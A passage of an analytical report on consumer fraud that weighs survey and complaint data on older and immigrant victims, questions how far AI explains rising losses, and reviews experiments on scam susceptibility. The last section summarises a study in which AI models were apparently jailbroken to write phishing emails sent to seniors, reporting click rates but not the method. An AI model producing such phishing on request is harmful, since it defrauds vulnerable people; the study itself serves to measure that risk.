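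Facebook posts or ads reached Urbina and José Aguilar, a leather worker in Minnesota who paid scammers posing as a Miami lawyer's staff. Charity Anastasio of the American Immigration Lawyers Association said that such ads often target Spanish speakers. But ProPublica cites no advertising records showing which settings the scammers chose, and an ad written in Spanish would mostly attract Spanish speakers whatever the settings.

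The timing of the complaints doesn't point especially to AI either. Chatbots had been public for almost two years before the 2024 election, but complaints doubled with the immigration crackdown, when more people urgently wanted a lawyer. Ross himself called desperation the main driver. Publicity may also have led more victims to complain. Others don't report because they fear being deported, as Urbina was, so the true number of victims is surely higher.

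### Can AI supply the vouching?

AI can help an outsider sound like a member, but in the classic schemes, a real member who brought in a new investor had usually put in money too, often had a profit to show, and would see that person again the following week.

Some of the evidence suggests that outsiders can commit affinity fraud without an introduction from a friend, since none of the victims in ProPublica's reporting needed one. The scammers used the reputation of Catholic Charities, and they also used a fake priest and a fake judge to take more than $18,000 over three months from a Honduran mother named Mariela. Aguilar's scammer thanked God with him for the approval of his paperwork. An LLM could do the same, and a cloned voice could add a fake endorsement from a pastor.

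An outsider could also use AI to win over real members, who would then vouch for the investment. WinCapita's founder ran the whole scheme from a website and email, rarely dealt with investors in person, and signed messages with the names of invented employees to make the club look bigger. Software could now do most of that work. Because a few people recruit many of the others, an outsider might need to convince only one or two well-connected members. Paying them commissions would help, as it apparently did in the SEC's cases.

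One counterargument is that the persuasive part of vouching is hard to fake. An endorsement from someone posing as a pastor fails as soon as a member phones the real one, so the impostor has to get paid quickly. That suits requests for gift cards or legal fees better than an investment that members will discuss for years. A chatbot also can't produce a real cousin who has just withdrawn a profit. An outsider would have to fund the first payouts and wait months for the news to spread. If AI made strangers as persuasive as friends, schemes advertised through mass media should have become more durable than the historical ones, which collapsed faster than other schemes.

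The second argument seems stronger for long-running investment schemes, and the first for frauds in which the scammer collects $10,000 or $20,000 and disappears. Immigrants who urgently need a lawyer are probably in more danger from AI impersonation than churchgoers with spare savings, who have time to ask around. The exception would be an outsider who uses AI to recruit a trusted member. None of the cases above shows this, but such a case would be slow to appear in enforcement records. Half of the schemes in Deason and colleagues' sample ran for more than three years before the SEC filed, and a quarter ran for more than five. At that pace, a scheme that used a chatbot to recruit a deacon in early 2025 would typically reach court in 2028.

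## Victimization surveys and complaint records

In a victimization survey, researchers ask a sample of the population whether they have been victims, so the results include losses that victims never reported to a regulator or a court. Complaint records cover only people who chose to file, but the FBI alone receives about a million complaints a year, so the records include the rare, very large losses that hardly anyone in a survey sample will have had. Surveys give a better estimate of how many people lose money, while complaints give more information about large losses. Neither gives a good count of the people whom scammers contacted without success.

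### How many people lose money

The US Department of Justice ran its first national fraud survey at the end of 2017. Interviewers asked roughly 51,200 adults about the previous 12 months. They explained that the questions covered occasions when someone had used tricks or lies to convince the respondent to pay, invest or donate money, then asked about seven kinds of fraud, from fake charities to invented debts. Anyone who had lost money and not got it back counted as a victim. In *Financial Fraud in the United States, 2017*, Morgan (2021) estimates that 1.25% of adults, or about 3 million people, were victims.

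The figure rises to 1.60% if everyone who answered yes to an opening question counts. It falls to 0.78% under the strictest definition, which excludes, for example, buyers who never tried to recover their money or still had some chance of doing so.

In its own survey that year, the FTC counted 15.9% of respondents as victims, nearly 13 times the Justice Department's share. The most common frauds involved weight-loss products, computer repairs and false claims that the person owed the government money, but the FTC also counted unauthorized charges for buying-club memberships. Nobody persuades the victim to pay in those cases, so the Justice Department's questions probably don't cover them. The Bureau of Justice Statistics, which designed the Justice Department's survey, compared it with other fraud data and concluded that each source uses different definitions and methods.

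Two surveys of the same country in the same year can therefore produce estimates of fraud that differ more than tenfold. If a new survey finds more victims than a different organization found in 2017, the wording of the questions could easily be the reason.

The Justice Department's figure has errors in both directions. People tend to remember events as more recent than they were, and Morgan made no correction for frauds that happened more than a year earlier. But interviewers skipped the fraud questions when one member of a household answered for another, which probably left out many people with dementia. The survey would also miss people who didn't yet know they had been defrauded. In early 2007, for example, most members of WinCapita, the Finnish Ponzi scheme, presumably thought they had made a good investment.

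The data are weakest on investment fraud. Morgan's estimate of 36,010 victims nationwide is based on ten or fewer people in the sample. Even with 51,200 adults, the survey is too small to measure investment fraud, the form that most affinity schemes take.

### Do older people lose money more often?

In Morgan's data the rate hardly changes with age. It is 1.28% at ages 18 to 24, 1.35% at 50 to 64 and 1.18% at 65 and over, and none of the differences between age groups is statistically significant. The National Institute of Justice's *Examining Financial Fraud Against Older Adults* (2024) used the same survey but divided respondents at 60, and found a rate of 1.33% at 60 and over and 1.21% under 60. That difference was not significant either, overall or for any single type of fraud. The margins of error allow for a modest gap, but not for older people becoming victims twice as often.

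According to the advocacy group Consumer Action (2007), the FTC's 2005 survey found that people aged 18 to 34 were more likely to be fraud victims than people aged 65 or older, contrary to common belief. Anderson reported the survey's results in *Consumer Fraud in the United States* (2007). Some other studies report higher fraud rates for older people than the Justice Department does, and the National Institute of Justice cites a range of 2.7% to 6.6% a year. But these studies differ in their definitions and populations, and a rate for older people alone can't show that they become victims more often than younger people.

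The National Institute of Justice reports that research has consistently found that scammers target older people more than younger ones. In the 2016 Health and Retirement Study, 34.8% of Americans aged 50 or older said that a fraud or investment scam had targeted or victimized them in the previous five years. If older people encounter more scams but lose money at about the same rate, they must fall for a smaller share of the scams they encounter. This inference is only suggestive because it combines studies with different methods. Behavioral tests measure susceptibility better.

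The evidence that older people lose more each time is stronger, though the survey shows only a small difference. Victims aged 60 and over lost $1,270 on average, compared with roughly $990 for younger victims, a figure calculated by subtracting older victims' losses from the national total. The median loss was $200 both for older victims and for victims of all ages, so the gap in averages comes from a few large losses.

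In the FBI's 2025 complaints, the gap is much wider. The averages below come from dividing each group's losses by its complaints.

| Age | Complaints | Losses | Average loss per complaint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 20 | 31,254 | $67 million | $2,100 |
| 20–29 | 112,069 | $563 million | $5,000 |
| 30–39 | 153,293 | $1.7 billion | $11,100 |
| 40–49 | 167,066 | $3.0 billion | $17,700 |
| 50–59 | 124,820 | $3.7 billion | $29,600 |
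| 60 and over | 201,266 | $7.7 billion | $38,500 |

Of the complaints from people in their twenties or older who gave an age, about 27% came from people aged 60 and over. That is close to their share of the adult population, which was about 29% in 2017 according to the Justice Department's survey figures. The complaints also show no sign that older people become victims unusually often.

The average loss per complaint rises with each decade of age, without a jump at 60. People in their fifties already lose nearly $30,000, so the increase looks more like a result of savings than of mental decline. Novak (2026) notes in *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans* that baby boomers, aged 62 to 80, hold about 51% of the country's wealth, while millennials hold 11%.

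Older victims may also pay more times. *Fraud victimization across the lifespan* used fraudsters' own records, including those of prize and psychic scams, and found that older people had a higher risk of repeat victimization and larger losses as a result. The Justice Department's survey is poorly suited to finding this because it counts someone who mails a psychic $40 every week for a year as one victim, and interviewers ask in detail only about the most recent incident of each type. The belief that older people lose money to fraud "more often" therefore looks wrong about the number of victims but may be right about the number of payments.

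### Ethnicity, language and migration

The data contain much less about close-knit communities. In Morgan's survey, 1.67% of Black adults were victims of fraud, compared with 1.19% of white adults, a statistically significant difference. The rates for Hispanic adults (1.15%) and Asian adults (0.90%) did not differ significantly from the rate for white adults. In the FTC's 2005 survey, by contrast, both Hispanic and African American people were more likely to be victims than non-Hispanic white people.

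Neither source breaks its rates down by language. The Justice Department's interviewers could work in languages other than English, but Morgan reports only the combined results. Consumer Action concluded from the 2005 survey that language was probably not a major factor, because most Hispanic victims said they were comfortable with English, but this doesn't follow. Suppose 800 of 1,000 Hispanic respondents are comfortable with English and 200 are not, and that 10% of the first group and 20% of the second are victims. Two-thirds of the victims would be comfortable with English, even though the second group faces twice the risk.

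Complaint records have a similar gap. In November 2025 the FBI warned Chinese speakers in the United States about criminals posing as health insurers and Chinese police, but its annual tables, which break complaints down by age, state and type of crime, do not show how many Chinese speakers complained. Puerto Rico, where most people speak Spanish, had the lowest complaint rate of any state or territory the FBI ranked, at 129 per 100,000 people, compared with 296 in California. Scammers may target Puerto Ricans less, or victims there may be less inclined to file with a federal agency on the mainland. *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (Anderson, 2021) found that Latino victims were less likely to complain than others, although differences across racial and ethnic groups were not significant overall.

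*Evaluating AI-Enabled deception vulnerability amongst Sub-Saharan-Africa migrants* reports a January 2026 survey of only 31 working professionals, 97% of them from Nigeria and most now living in the United Kingdom or the United States. They answered an online questionnaire circulated on LinkedIn and WhatsApp. Nearly a quarter said that an AI-enabled scam had targeted them in the previous 12 months. Having been a target was the strongest predictor of a high score on a vulnerability index. Sending money home and years spent abroad made no significant difference.

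The finding about earlier scams is close to circular. The index combines four answers: how much people worried about scams, whether a scam had recently targeted them, how confident they were at spotting AI content, and how much effort they put into verifying messages. One of the statistical models uses three of those answers to predict the index, so it unsurprisingly explains 88% of the variation. The same flaw undermines the finding that verifying messages protects people. The remittance result avoids this flaw because remittances are not part of the index, but with 31 people the study could have detected only a very large effect. The questionnaire also had no question about whether respondents had lost money. All the respondents had at least a bachelor's degree, so they may have little in common with an asylum-seeker looking for a lawyer on Facebook.

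### The FBI's count of AI complaints

In 2025 the FBI's complaint center received 1,008,597 complaints, with losses of $20.9 billion. For the first time, its annual report counted the complaints that refer to AI. There were 22,364 of them (2.2% of all complaints), with losses of $893 million (4.3% of all losses). People aged 60 and over filed 14% of the complaints that refer to AI (3,143) but had 39% of the losses ($352 million).

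Complaints that mention AI involve nearly twice the usual loss on average, mostly because so many of them are about investments, where losses are large anyway. Investment complaints make up 71% of the AI-related losses. Comparing losses within each type of crime is fairer, and the table below shows this comparison for five types, calculated from the FBI's totals for all ages.

| Type of crime | Share of complaints that mention AI | Average loss, AI mentioned | Average loss, all complaints |
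| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investment | 6.0% | $145,000 | $118,500 |
| Romance and confidence | 2.7% | $30,400 | $40,100 |
| Tech and customer support | 1.2% | $33,900 | $44,700 |
| Government impersonation | 0.8% | $27,200 | $24,600 |
| Phishing and spoofing | 0.4% | $12,800 | $1,100 |

Romance scam victims who mentioned AI lost less than average, although one would expect a tireless chatbot to help scammers most in this kind of fraud. Those who mention AI may have noticed something odd and stopped paying sooner, so the lower losses don't show that AI makes romance scams less effective. Most phishing complainants lose nothing, so the few who lost a lot and then looked into what had happened could account for the higher average loss among those who mentioned AI.

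The count of AI-related complaints is probably too low in one respect, because victims often can't tell whether a scammer used AI. A text message written by an LLM looks like any other, and a victim who chatted with a scammer for two months has no way to know whether a person or a model wrote the replies. The FBI notes that investment losses with a reported link to AI came to $632 million, while all investment losses exceeded $8 billion, and concludes that many victims don't realize how far AI may be involved. That may well be true, but the same gap would appear if most investment scammers used no AI.

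The count is probably too high in other respects. The FBI defines an "AI Related" complaint as one whose reported information refers to AI, so a victim's guess is enough. By 2025 people had read so much about deepfakes that they might suspect one whenever a persuasive stranger had a flattering photograph. A complaint can also mention AI because the scammer claimed to be selling it. A victim of a scheme like EminiFX, which offered supposed AI trading software, would naturally mention AI even if a friend from church had done all the persuading. Since investment complaints account for most of the AI-related losses, complaints like these could make up a large part of the total.

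Some of the complaints aren't about fraud in the ordinary sense, including 1,764 about extortion and 763 about harassment or stalking. The crime types the FBI lists account for about 13,500 of the 22,364 complaints, which leaves roughly 40% without a listed type.

The extent to which these errors offset each other is unknown, so the true share of losses involving AI could be several times 4.3% or well below it. The complaints alone are not enough to determine which.

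Even so, some organizations scale up the FBI's figures. The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) puts losses to AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion. Both that figure and the group's estimate for all online crime are about seven times the FBI's. The multiplication may correct for people who never complained, but it doesn't correct for complaints that wrongly mention AI or wrongly leave it out.

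### How fast older people's losses are growing

According to the FBI's report, complaints from people aged 60 and over rose 37% in 2025, and their losses rose 59%, from about $4.9 billion to $7.7 billion. The average loss per complaint rose only about 16%, so more of the increase came from additional complaints than from larger losses. News reports sometimes mistakenly give 37% as the growth in losses.

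Investment fraud accounts for nearly 60% of the 2025 increase in older people's losses. Their investment complaints rose from 9,448 to 16,926, while the average loss per complaint rose only about 7%, from $194,000 to $208,000. The growth in investment losses therefore came mostly from additional complaints, which may reflect more victims or more reporting by victims.

Older people filed 2,856 phishing and spoofing complaints in 2023, 23,252 in 2024 and 48,064 in 2025. Phishing against them is unlikely to have increased 17-fold in two years. Giving an age is optional on the FBI's form, and about one complaint in five in 2025 did not include one. If more people began giving their age, the figures for older people would rise without any change in crime. The FBI's tables don't show how much this contributed to the increase.

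Rijo (2026), in *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress*, reports that people aged 60 and over filed 469,597 fraud reports with the FTC in 2025. About 123,000 of them, roughly a quarter, involved a loss of money. Losses totaled just over $3 billion, less than half the FBI's figure for the same age group and year. People may complain to one agency, both or neither, so adding the two totals would count some victims twice.

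According to Inland News Today's *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (2026), the 6% of older victims who lost $100,000 or more account for 70% of the FTC's dollar total. There were 6,769 such reports in 2025, up from 1,136 in 2020. The total would barely move if an LLM doubled the number of older people who lost $300 to a text message, but it would rise sharply if an LLM helped a few thousand scammers empty retirement accounts.

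### What people don't report

Morgan found that only 14% of fraud victims told the police. About 10% reported to a federal consumer agency, a category that includes the FTC and the FBI's complaint center, while 77% told family or friends. Two studies don't support officials' common assumption that older people are especially unwilling to report fraud. The National Institute of Justice found that 19% of victims aged 60 and over told the police, which implies a rate of about 12% for younger victims, although it repeats the assumption in its review of earlier research. Anderson likewise found no significant link between a victim's age and the likelihood of complaining.

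In the Justice Department's survey, 47% of older victims who lost more than $1,270 told the police, compared with 13% of those who lost less. This difference in reporting partly explains why the average loss for older people is about 30 times higher in the FBI's complaints than in the survey. The eight years between the two sources and the survey's difficulty measuring investment fraud also contribute.

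The FTC adjusts reported losses to account for fraud that people never report. In *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025), it estimated that fraud cost older adults between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion in 2024, depending on the method. According to Rijo, the estimate for 2025 is between $13.3 billion and $119.5 billion. That range is about 4 to 40 times what older people reported.

The range is so wide because nobody knows how many people report a very large loss. A rough calculation shows how much depends on this. Reported losses of $100,000 or more come to about $2.1 billion, and all smaller ones to about $0.9 billion. If victims report every loss of $100,000 or more but only 8% of the money they lose in smaller amounts, the true total is

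$2.1 billion + $0.9 billion ÷ 0.08 ≈ $13.4 billion.

If they report only 2.5% of the money whatever the size of the loss, it is

$3.0 billion ÷ 0.025 = $120 billion.

These illustrative assumptions were chosen to match the two ends of the range, and the FTC's own may differ. Novak quotes the agency as saying that the scale of underreporting, "particularly when losses are high, is not well understood."

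The survey results suggest that people report large losses more often than small ones, which is a reason to doubt the high end of the range. Affinity fraud is a reason to give the high end more weight, because someone who loses $200,000 to a friend's investment scheme has a strong reason to tell the police but also a strong reason not to if they still attend the same church.

Better figures seem unlikely to arrive soon. The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended in 2025 that agencies develop a government-wide estimate of scams and a definition of the term. It told a congressional committee in 2026 that the FBI disagreed with both recommendations.

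### Looking for AI in the totals

If AI were the main reason for rising losses, growth should have sped up some time after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

| Year | Losses reported to the FBI, all ages | Growth | Losses reported to the FTC, aged 60 and over | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | | $0.6 billion | |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | 64% | $1.0 billion | 67% |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | 49% | $1.6 billion | 60% |
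| 2023 | $12.5 billion | 21% | $1.9 billion | 19% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | 33% | $2.4 billion | 26% |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | 26% | $3.0 billion | 25% |

In both series, losses grew fastest before scammers could have made much use of LLMs. This doesn't prove AI had no effect. Growth might have slowed even more without it, and the two largest annual dollar increases in the FBI series came in 2024 and 2025. But attributing the rise since 2022 to AI would still require explaining the faster rise before it.

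Cryptocurrency is an obvious alternative explanation for the growth in losses. Complaints involving it account for $4.3 billion, or 56%, of older people's losses in the FBI's 2025 data, up from $1.7 billion in 2023. Victims can use it to send their life savings abroad in an afternoon, with little chance of getting the money back. Gangs that use trafficked workers also run much of the cryptocurrency investment fraud, so some of the growth may reflect an increase in the number of people they hold. Publicity and easier reporting could also raise the totals.

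Even a perfect count of scams that use AI would not measure AI's effect on fraud. If a scammer who used to write his own messages now has ChatGPT write them and still defrauds 40 people a year, all 40 would count as AI cases even though AI had added nothing to their losses. Measuring the effect would require knowing how many of them would have kept their money if he had written the messages himself, which cannot be learned from a complaint form.

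If cheap translation has had a large effect, losses should have risen faster among people whom scammers previously couldn't address in their own language than among English speakers of similar age and wealth. Neither agency's published totals allow that comparison. The Justice Department's 2017 survey is a useful baseline because interviewers completed it five years before ChatGPT's release. Repeating it with the same questions would show whether the share of adults who lose money has changed, though the sample would have to be several times larger to show much about investment fraud or any one language community.

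## Behavioral tests of older people's susceptibility

The surveys suggest that older people encounter more scams than younger people but lose money about as often, which would make them harder to fool. Surveys can only test this indirectly, because they count only the frauds that respondents recognize, remember and admit to. Some researchers have instead staged scams and recorded who went along with them, or asked people to tell real material from fake. Most of the staged scams involved no AI, though one test sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 seniors.

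### A fake call about Social Security

In *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*, Yu, Mottola and colleagues (2023) invented a government agency, the US Retirement Protection Task Force, to see which older people would cooperate with it. In October 2021, they began contacting 644 people in the Chicago area in the agency's name. The participants had a mean age of 85.6 and belonged to a long-running study of aging, but the researchers did not tell them about this test.

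The test began with a letter that told participants about a possible breach of their account and asked them to call an 800 number or log in to a website. A second letter followed a month later, and the 223 participants with email addresses got the same message by email. A live agent also tried to phone everyone twice. The agent mentioned suspicious activity on the account, asked whether a requested change was legitimate, and recorded whether the person questioned the call or disclosed any information.

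| Response | People | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never answered or called in | 441 | 68.5% |
| Spoke to the agent, was skeptical and gave no information | 97 | 15.1% |
| Spoke to the agent without skepticism, or gave information | 106 | 16.4% |

Nearly three-quarters of the last group, or 12% of all participants, gave personal information. Close to 5% of all participants gave the last four digits of their Social Security number.

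The 16.4% figure depends on both how many people answered the phone and how many of them believed the caller. Of the 203 people who spoke to the agent, 52% went along with the scam. Most of the people who avoided it, 441 in all, never picked up. An automated caller could keep ringing them at little cost, although people who ignore unknown numbers may also be harder to fool.

Twelve of the 17 people who called the 800 number complied, compared with about half of those who answered a call. The sample is small, but the result fits Herley's argument that people who reply to a scam are the most likely to pay.

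The people who went along scored lowest on scam awareness. They also answered 73% of financial literacy questions correctly, compared with 80% for the skeptics. The skeptics scored highest on cognitive tests, but the difference was statistically significant only when they were compared with people who never answered. About 4% of the skeptics had dementia, compared with 14% of each of the other groups. When the researchers excluded everyone with dementia, only scam awareness, of these three measures, still differed clearly between the groups. Age, income, loneliness and general trust in others hardly differed between them.

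Yu and colleagues think a real scam would succeed more often, because their agent applied no pressure and real fraudsters impersonate agencies that people have heard of. But the test involved no request for money, and someone could end up in the last group just by not expressing doubt. The participants had spent years giving personal information to researchers, which may have made them more cooperative than their neighbors. Because everyone in the sample was at least 64, the experiment can't show whether older people are easier to fool than younger ones.

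### Phishing emails and text messages

Pehlivanoglu, Shoenfelt and colleagues (2024), in *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype*, tested 182 people in Florida aged 18 to 90. For 30 days they sent two mock phishing emails a day, addressed by first name, to each person's own inbox. They scored each person from 0 to 3, with one point each for having at least once opened an email, clicked a link, and typed something into the linked page. Later, in the laboratory, the same people rated how suspicious 40 emails looked, half of which were phishing.

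Older participants did worse on both tests. The estimate for the inbox test implies that a 70-year-old had about three times a 30-year-old's odds of a higher (worse) score, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 6 times. The researchers adjusted for education, income and computer literacy, among other things. But part of the score is for opening an email, which by itself rarely costs anyone money.

The researchers also tested blood samples for APOE e4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease, and found it in 46 people. Among these carriers, older people with weaker working memory did worst on both tests. (Working memory is the ability to hold information in mind while using it. The researchers measured it by asking participants to repeat strings of digits backward.) Among the other 136 participants, working memory made no difference to the effect of age. This result is fragile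 because it only just reached statistical significance, working memory was the only one of seven cognitive abilities that mattered, and the carriers had an average age of 42, so few of them can have been old.

In *Short Message Service (SMS) Phishing Attacks and Defenses*, Pritom, Sanjari and colleagues (2026) review the research and conclude that people of different ages are about equally good at spotting fake texts in the laboratory, but that older people respond to them more in practice. They cite response rates of 25% for people aged 45 and over and 4.2% for those aged 18 to 24.

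Those rates come from *Users Really Do Respond To Smishing* (2022), an experiment in which 265 people received fake texts, such as one about a Walmart gift card. Only about 12 of them (4.5%) were 45 or over, so the 25% response rate for that group represents three people. If the group's true rate were 10%, the rate observed among people aged 35 to 44, a sample of 12 would still include three or more responders about one time in nine. People aged 18 to 24 had lower odds of responding than those aged 25 to 34, but that is weak evidence about retirees.

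The gap between laboratory and field results is wider for ethnicity. In a laboratory study that Pritom and colleagues describe, Hispanic or Latino participants were the most accurate at spotting fake texts, at 93.2%. In the field experiment, 21.7% of Mexican American participants and 19.6% of African American participants responded, compared with 7.8% of white participants. These groups are small too (21.7% is five people), and the two studies used different people and messages. Still, people probably read a text more carefully when a researcher has just asked them whether it is fake.

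### Cloned voices and fake faces

Older people usually do worse in the voice tests. Herrmann and Cui (2025), in *Impaired Prosodic Processing but Not Hearing Function*, played sentences to 58 people aged 22 to 38 and 60 people aged 54 to 79. Half of the voices were recordings of human speakers, and the rest came from Google's text-to-speech software. The older group more often mistook the software for a person, but recognized real speakers about as well as the younger group did. The gap appeared again in two more experiments.

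The age gap remained when the researchers removed high frequencies from the recordings. Hearing loss usually affects those frequencies first, so this is evidence against it as the cause. People who could identify emotions such as anger or fear from tone of voice were better at spotting the software. Older participants were worse at identifying emotions, but this accounted for only part of the age gap.

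*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) reports a much larger test, an online game in which 1,768 players correctly identified 71.2% of fake clips but only 64.1% of real ones. In a 2021 version of the game, both figures were about 73%. Fakes from commercial voice services were the hardest to catch, and players identified 61.3% of them. The researchers found no meaningful trend with age, but they compared players only up to age 49, and the players were volunteers. In the 2021 version, older players did worse.

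Tests with clones of specific people more closely resemble a grandparent scam. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) cites experiments in which listeners took a clone for the real speaker about 80% of the time. Its evidence that older people are easier to fool is again the 2021 game. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) puts accuracy in most studies between 60% and 80%, but mentions one in which people recognized a clone of a professor they knew as a clone only 37% of the time. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), 22 people listened to clips of scam-call scripts and classified 37.5% of them correctly, which is worse than guessing.

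None of these experiments played older people a clone of a relative's voice, so it is uncertain how well their results apply to grandparent scams. Being better at recognizing cloned voices might not help much, because a grandmother who judged voices as accurately as the players in Müller and Choong's game would reject her real grandchild's voice 36% of the time.

Washburn, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *When fakes feel real*, showed real and AI-generated faces to 61 people aged 18 to 37 and 86 people aged 60 to 89 and asked how real each looked. Both groups rated the AI-generated faces as more real than the real ones, and the difference was much larger in the older group. On a scale from −5 to 5, real faces averaged about 0.2 in both groups, while AI-generated faces averaged 0.4 in the younger group and 1.3 in the older group. This could matter for profile pictures in romance scams, but the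 experiment did not test whether participants would trust or pay the person pictured.

Studies of deepfake videos conflict on how age affects detection. *Deepfakes and scientific knowledge dissemination* found that older adults were less accurate at identifying deepfakes than younger adults. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* found that detection rose by 3.3 percentage points for every ten years of age. However, the second study tested people on a single deepfake, so its result may depend on that video.

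### Why the results on age conflict

The tests differ in their tasks and in which older people took part. *Spot the Scam* (Alberts, Espiritu and Castel, 2026), another email test, compared 106 students with 108 older adults from a website that pays people to take part in studies. The students correctly labeled 74% of scam emails and the older adults 73%. The older adults did slightly worse on legitimate emails, correctly labeling 55% compared with the students' 60%.

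| Test | Task | Older participants | Older compared with younger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pehlivanoglu and colleagues, inbox | Handle email as usual | Up to 90, normal cognition | Worse |
| Pehlivanoglu and colleagues, laboratory | Rate emails | The same people | Worse |
| Alberts and colleagues | Label emails | 54 to 81, paid online volunteers | Same on scams |
| Herrmann and Cui | Label voices | 53 to 79, paid online volunteers, no hearing aids | Worse |
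| Müller and Choong | Label voices | Nobody over 49 in the comparison | No trend |
| Washburn and colleagues | Rate faces | 60 to 89, healthy enough for a brain scanner | Worse on fakes |

Who volunteers for these studies is part of the explanation. A 70-year-old who takes online studies for money is probably better with computers than most people that age. In *Phishing suspiciousness in older and younger adults*, about 88% of the older participants knew what phishing was, compared with 71% of the younger ones, and the researchers warn that their older sample was unusually well educated. Samples like these can hide a disadvantage among older people in general. They also leave out most people with dementia and people who rarely go online.

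Many other studies use self-reports. A common questionnaire, for example, asks people how strongly they agree that they pick up every call, including calls from strangers, but someone can know the right answer and still pick up. Past victims also have trouble reporting what happened to them. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, about 7% of the people who went along had previously reported being defrauded, compared with 13% of the skeptics. The difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that self-reported victims are the most likely to be fooled next.

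People's ability to detect scams is also only weakly related to whether they act on them. When Pehlivanoglu and colleagues gave both kinds of test to the same people, the correlation between the scores was −0.21, so each score accounted for about 4% of the variation in the other. Participants in laboratory tests are told that some of the messages are fake, and in many of these tests half of them are. At home, most emails and calls are genuine or at least harmless, and nobody warns the recipient. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues note that earlier experiments with unannounced phishing emails consistently found older people more vulnerable, while laboratory results were mixed.

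**Few people over 80** take part. Yu and colleagues' sample is the main exception, but it had no younger comparison group.

It also had few minority participants, since about 92% were white. Beach, Czaja and colleagues (2020), in *Vulnerability to Financial Scams Among Older Adults*, recruited 720 white, African American and Hispanic people aged 60 and over, but only asked them to rate how credible six scam scenarios seemed. In *Susceptibility to Scams in Older Black and White Adults*, older Black adults gave less susceptible answers than older white adults, a difference equivalent to being about 16 years younger. By contrast, Black participants in the text-message experiment responded more often. But the study of older adults used questionnaires, while the text-message experiment measured behavior and included hardly anyone over 45.

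Immigrant communities are nearly absent from these tests. Herrmann and Cui accepted only native English speakers born in the United States, Pehlivanoglu and colleagues required participants to speak English, and Müller and Choong used only English recordings. An older person who speaks mainly Haitian Creole or Korean could not have taken the first two tests and would have found the third very hard.

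### Cognitive decline, loneliness and wealth

Age may predict susceptibility partly because of other things that tend to come with it, such as cognitive decline. In the comparison of Black and white adults, susceptibility scores were higher with each additional year of age, but this effect shrank by more than a third when the researchers took cognitive test scores into account. Some effect remained, so either age matters in some other way or the tests missed some of the decline.

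Cognitive ability also explains only a modest part of who falls for scams. In *The Relevance of Cognitive Abilities in Fraud Detection*, Zhang, Charness and Boot (2023) asked 230 cognitively normal older people to judge ten descriptions of fraudulent and honest offers. Reasoning, memory and processing speed together explained 14% of the variation in their accuracy, and none of the three predicted it independently of the others. Some of the remaining 86% must be noise, because the test had only ten items. But a bank that screened its older customers for memory problems would miss many of those at risk.

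The relationship between cognition and scam susceptibility may not run in one direction. *Mild Cognitive Decline Is a Risk Factor for Scam Vulnerability* compared 50 older people in Japan who had cognitive decline with 51 who did not. Among those with decline, people with better cognitive function were more vulnerable to scams, according to a questionnaire. This may be because, as *Practical judgment in aging* suggests, people with slight problems may still make complicated decisions without supervision, while people with serious problems often have someone watching over them. That study's differences in scam susceptibility were not statistically significant, so this remains a hypothesis. It would fit Yu and colleagues' finding that dementia was as common among people who never answered as among those who went along.

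**Loneliness** made no difference in Yu and colleagues' experiment, and Alberts and colleagues found that it did not help predict who could spot a scam email. But when DeLiema, Gao and colleagues (2024) surveyed 934 known victims of mass-marketing scams, with a mean age of 74.7, for *Self-Reported Fraud Versus Observed Victimization Incidents*, the lonelier people among them had been victims more often. So had those who answered calls from unknown numbers, opened all their mail or liked financial risks.

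These findings could all be right. Loneliness may do little to impair people's judgment of a single email, but it may make them more willing to keep talking to a stranger or reply to the next letter. That would matter most in slow scams such as romance baiting, which a brief call or a set of 24 emails can't reproduce. DeLiema and colleagues surveyed people who were already victims, so the fraud may also have made them lonely.

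**Wealth** is the hardest of the three to study this way, because researchers can't take people's savings to measure their losses. Yu and colleagues found similar household incomes across the groups, but their top category was $75,000 or more. Income is also a poor guide to an 85-year-old's savings. Two people who each give a caller the last four digits of their Social Security number count the same in the experiment, even if one has $4,000 to lose and the other has $400,000.

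## Experiments with AI-written and personalized phishing

To find out whether AI makes a scam work better, researchers have to send both AI-written messages and others for comparison. Four recent studies did parts of this. Only one recruited older people specifically, and it had nothing to compare the AI emails with.

### AI-written emails to 108 seniors

Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent 268 AI-written phishing emails to 108 senior volunteers in California. Twelve people clicked a link, which is 11% of the people and 4.5% of the emails. Each person received one to three emails, so the 11% partly reflects repeated attempts. With so few participants, the true share of similar people who would click could be from about 6% to 18%.

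The volunteers came from a large seniors' community and a seniors' computer club and had agreed to take part in a study about emails, so they were probably harder to fool than most people their age. The choice of emails, however, made success more likely. Reuters reporters collaborated on the study, and according to their investigation, which Carrier Management republished, they generated several dozen emails and picked the nine that seemed most likely to succeed, as a fraudster probably would.

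The emails offered things that might appeal to older people in general, such as discounts, but contained almost nothing about the individual recipient. The study had no human-written emails or younger recipients, so it can't show that AI writes better phishing emails than people do, or that seniors are easier targets. For a rough comparison, Reuters cites the security company Proofpoint, whose clients sent millions of test scam emails to their own employees. About 5.8% of those succeeded, compared with 4.5% in the seniors study. The emails and recipients were too different for the gap to mean much, but it doesn't suggest that the seniors were unusually gullible.

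Comparisons between chatbots are even weaker. Eight of the 12 clicks were on emails from Meta AI, and none were on emails from ChatGPT or DeepSeek. But ChatGPT accounted for 33 emails, and that many would draw no clicks about one time in five if each had a 4.5% chance of a click. The study also used only nine different emails, so it is hard to tell whether an email did better because of the model that wrote it or the story it told.

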